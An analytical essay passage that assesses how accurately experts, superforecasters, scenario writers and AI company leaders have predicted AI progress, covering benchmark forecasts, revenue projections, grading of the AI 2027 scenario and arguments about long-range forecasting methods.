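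His comparison mixes different kinds of evidence. The panel's questions had written rules, but other figures come from an article he published in March 2025, and he says those figures weren't formal forecasts. He judges about three of them to be on track and three or four too slow. His verdict on company leaders is an unscored rule of thumb.

The date of the comparison also favours his conclusion. By October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year may already have proved too low, but it can't yet have proved too high. Todd predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by December, and he admits that this may be too optimistic. But later results can't change the fact that models came close to his 2030 score on FrontierMath more than three years early, so the bias can't explain everything.

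Researchers did especially badly on mathematics. In a large survey in December 2024, their median date for AI to solve a famous open question, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of these problems in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't formally confirmed it and may need years to do so. But respondents to the same survey also gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Since HLMI covers every task, they in effect expected machines to surpass people at everything twelve years before solving such a problem. Because the two forecasts were inconsistent, the error in one is a poor guide to the error in the other.

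### The Forecasting Research Institute's questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a better sample, because its organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

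These four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because language models improved at all of these tasks together. The participants also overestimated progress on some technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Correcting for a general tendency to underestimate new technology would have made those forecasts worse.

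Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of all the answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The AI Digest results are medians too, so their accuracy doesn't show that a typical respondent forecast well.

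The Forecasting Research Institute found the same underestimation in late 2025, when it asked its standing panel about LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

That set had only 15 problems, so the experts were predicting about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, three different ones in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. Luck matters in such a small set, because a model that solves a third of these problems on average will usually get between three and seven right. Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025, or eight out of 15, so luck is less likely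 to explain the whole error.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey from six years earlier, in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that they had got the pace about right overall.

### Grading *AI 2027* and Cotra's list

Forecasters who expected very fast progress have mostly overestimated its speed on their own measures. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a change predicted to take ten months takes about 15. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

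That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Giving each prediction equal weight raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%. Todd, who links to an update by Lifland and colleagues, puts the overall pace at 70% to 90%. An event that the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen in February 2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace and in January 2028 at 90%.

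Even this aggressive scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

Naam calculates that the scenario's figures for the length of tasks AI can complete were more than 100 times too high for real work. By this estimate, AI agents working at 80% reliability can complete research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Some of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long newcomers take, and experts may be up to ten times faster. A hundredfold error equals 6.6 doublings, which would take a little over two years if task length doubles every four months, and longer on Naam's slower trend for real work.

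Cotra graded herself more informally in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). In January she had named five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad, both 80% tasks, and had probably made a simple commercial game. They had also arguably done publishable mathematics, a 20% task, though perhaps without writing it up well enough for a journal. They were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

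Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she had given five of her ten tasks an 80% chance of being complete by December and the other five a 20% chance, which implies about five completions by then. By August, two to four were complete, so her probabilities could still have been well calibrated. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

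### Misses by company leaders

In March 2025 Amodei predicted a world "in three to six months, where AI is writing 90% of the code", and said that within twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the first forecast unmet after seven months, even on the charitable reading that it applied only to Anthropic. *2025 in AI predictions* also marks it false, and rejects the number of lines as a relevant measure. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. That share had been in single digits before February 2025, so Amodei was right that it would rise very quickly, though wrong about the date.

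AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, lists two more misses. Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 clearly failed. Altman had written that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'". Calling that a miss is more debatable, because he wrote only "may" and companies did start using coding agents that year. The site tracks the most publicized predictions and had settled only five by September 2026, too few to estimate how often leaders are wrong.

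These cases show a weakness in Todd's advice to read "six months" as six to 18 months. The full delay is known only after the predicted event happens, and the delay for Musk's prediction is still growing. A rule based on predictions that eventually came true will make leaders look more reliable than they are.

Anthropic made a much larger forecast in March 2025, when it told the American government that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The company's definition includes intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. This forecast can be checked soon, although it is unclear whether an unreleased model would count as having emerged.

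### From one year to ten

Accuracy usually falls as forecasters look further ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that found superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The 240 days gained through skill are valuable for forecasting an election, but few compared with the years until an AGI date in the 2040s.

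Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) studied far longer periods in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of political risks over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

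This is some evidence that short-range skill can carry over. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give forecasters a fair chance. AI test scores can go from almost nothing to nearly perfect in two years, so the result may not apply to them.

Direct evidence on AI is less encouraging. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. That year's results therefore give planners almost no basis for deciding whose HLMI date to trust.

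Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. An important difference between them is how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards AGI.

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to AGI within ten years, and then AI does surprisingly well on a test. If that result was twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, the chance should rise to 46%. If it was just as likely in a world where AI masters tests without becoming general, the chance should stay at 30%. Todd's evidence that most people underestimated AI should therefore change some forecasters' dates much more than others'.

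Small errors in a growth rate also compound. In the AI Digest survey, the difference between threefold and 4.8-fold growth put the revenue forecast off by a factor of 1.6 after one year, and at those rates it would be off by a factor of ten after five. Starting from $30.4 billion, five years of threefold growth would bring annual revenue to $7.4 trillion, and 4.8-fold growth would bring it to $77 trillion, more than half of what the world now produces in a year. Growth would have to slow before then, so a long-range forecaster must predict when, which a one-year forecaster can usually ignore.

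Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows that AI can succeed at a task without eliminating the job. In 2016 he predicted that computers would read scans better than any human and that the profession would disappear within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining that the profession survived because faster and cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. He had also modelled the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. He was closer to right about the technology. By his estimate, regulators have since approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans.

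When used as evidence about AGI, benchmarks have the same weakness. RE-Bench tests research skills, but its problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike the work in a real project with millions of lines of code. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so few last long enough to build a ten-year record. Forecasting questions can also lose their meaning. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category four months into the year, so the question was never answered.

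AI forecasters may help to measure how forecasting skill fades. In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. Developers can restrict such a system to old data and test it on events that have since happened, though a language model may have learned the outcomes in training. Good results on ordinary questions might not carry over to other kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

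### Tasks AI can partly do and tasks it can't

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that the best forecasting method depends on how well AI already does a task. Extending a trend usually works better once AI has some basic competence. For tasks that AI can't do, or does very badly, he prefers to reason from first principles about how much computation, data and feedback they require.

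Erdil gives examples of people who mistook the AI of their day for the AI of the future. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which included no programming, mathematics or image generation. Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the tasks that existing language models could affect, about 20% of the total by wages, and assumed that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost. Even large savings on less than 5% of tasks add little to output, but the estimate leaves out everything AI may learn to do later.

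The scored forecasts fit the first half of Erdil's argument fairly well. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, where the best models had already had some success. Forecasters did much worse on olympiad gold in 2022, on hard programming problems when the best models could solve one in 15, and on famous open problems in mathematics. Cybench is an exception, because models already scored 35% and respondents' forecasts were still far too low.

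Low scores mislead people partly because the scale is S-shaped. A one-unit gain raises a model's score from 2% to 5%, but it would raise a score of 10% to 23% and a score of 50% to 73%. Steady progress can therefore look like no progress while scores are near zero. Todd says he had failed to appreciate this when he made his earlier forecasts.

These results don't show that forecasting from first principles would have done better, because they include no forecasts made that way. Erdil makes one himself. He assumes that people will find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's when the total computation they have used reaches some point between the amount already used, which he puts at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for evolution's search. He treats each factor of ten as equally likely. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 factors of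 ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because AI developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

That answer depends almost entirely on the limits of the range. If the search needed at most 10³⁶ operations, the same reasoning would give 50% before halving. If people had spent only 10²⁶ so far, the original upper limit would give 16%. Erdil's method avoids the mistake of assuming that future AI will resemble present AI, but it has little track record beyond Moravec's forecast, which missed its date, and Kurzweil's, whose date has not yet passed.
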